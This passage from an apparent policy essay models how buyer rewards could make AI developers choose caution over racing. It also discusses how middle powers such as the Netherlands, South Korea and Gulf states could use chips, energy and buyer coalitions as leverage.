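Whatever B does, A gains R/2 in business by being cautious but loses 1, so caution is the better choice when R is more than 2. If R is 3, for example, a cautious A gets 4.5 instead of 4 if B is also cautious, and 3 instead of 2.5 if B races.

If buyers refused to buy from anyone when both developers race, a reward (R) of only 1 would be enough to make caution worthwhile against a reckless rival. This would help less than it seems, because racing against a cautious rival would still be the better choice until R reached 2. With a reward between 1 and 2, the buyers would turn the race into a game of chicken, in which one developer is cautious and the other takes advantage.

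The required reward, R, grows as buyers get worse at telling which developer is safer. If they identify the safer developer with probability q, R must be more than 1/(q − 0.5), which is 4 at 75 percent accuracy and 10 at 60 percent. If they do no better than chance, no reward is large enough. Better evaluations could therefore help as much as a much larger budget.

Other customers may favor the faster developer because its products are cheaper or arrive sooner. If they give it business worth 3, even buyers with perfect information must offer more than 5. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because price strongly affects demand for open models.

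### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Middle powers are countries that lack a leading developer but have something the leaders want. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Gulf states offer energy and money, and the European Union and India offer large markets.

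Chip equipment gives a country the most power to act alone because buyers can't get it elsewhere. But withholding it works slowly, since chipmakers can keep using the machines they have. The Netherlands has already used part of this power on one side's behalf by restricting sales to China at American urging. Energy is easier to replace, because a developer that can't build in Qatar can build somewhere else. Democracies can hardly withhold talent, since their researchers are free to emigrate.

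A country that joins one side can get scarce technology quickly, as Qatar did, but it then risks being taken for granted. Suppose each superpower would give concessions worth up to 10 to win a country's business. While the country can choose freely, it can ask either one for nearly 10. Once its companies build on one side's systems, switching becomes expensive, as in a standards war. If switching would cost it 6, the rival's best offer is worth only 4 to it, so its supplier can keep it by offering slightly more than that.

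Hedging preserves that bargaining power. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia joined the Shanghai organization and also use American chips. The November chip rule then required licenses for most shipments to all three. This shows how exposed a hedging country is when only one side can supply what it needs. It isn't clear evidence of punishment, because the rule did the same for Singapore and Thailand, which haven't joined. The United States is also trying to make alignment more attractive, with a State Department program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)).

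Building a domestic alternative is difficult. Lambert and Brand found that European models were the base for 58 percent of new adaptations on Hugging Face in January 2024 but only 4 percent in February 2026. Even in South Korea, local models were the base for 14.9 percent of developers' new releases.

Joining a group looks like a more promising way for a country to influence safety than hedging alone. A hedging country has limited bargaining power and will be tempted to use it to get cheaper chips. In the example above, if each country's business is worth 0.5 to a developer, one country can't change the developer's choice, but five together offer 2.5, which is enough to make caution the better option. The group could also share the cost of an evaluator that no member could afford alone.

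Such a group would be hard to hold together. Any one of its six members could leave for a cheaper supplier and still benefit from the caution the other five were paying for. If two left, the reward would fall to 2 and developers would no longer gain by being careful. The Shanghai organization seems poorly suited to this because one of the rivals hosts it. A more independent group would have to reward the safer developer even when that meant buying from a country some of its members distrust.
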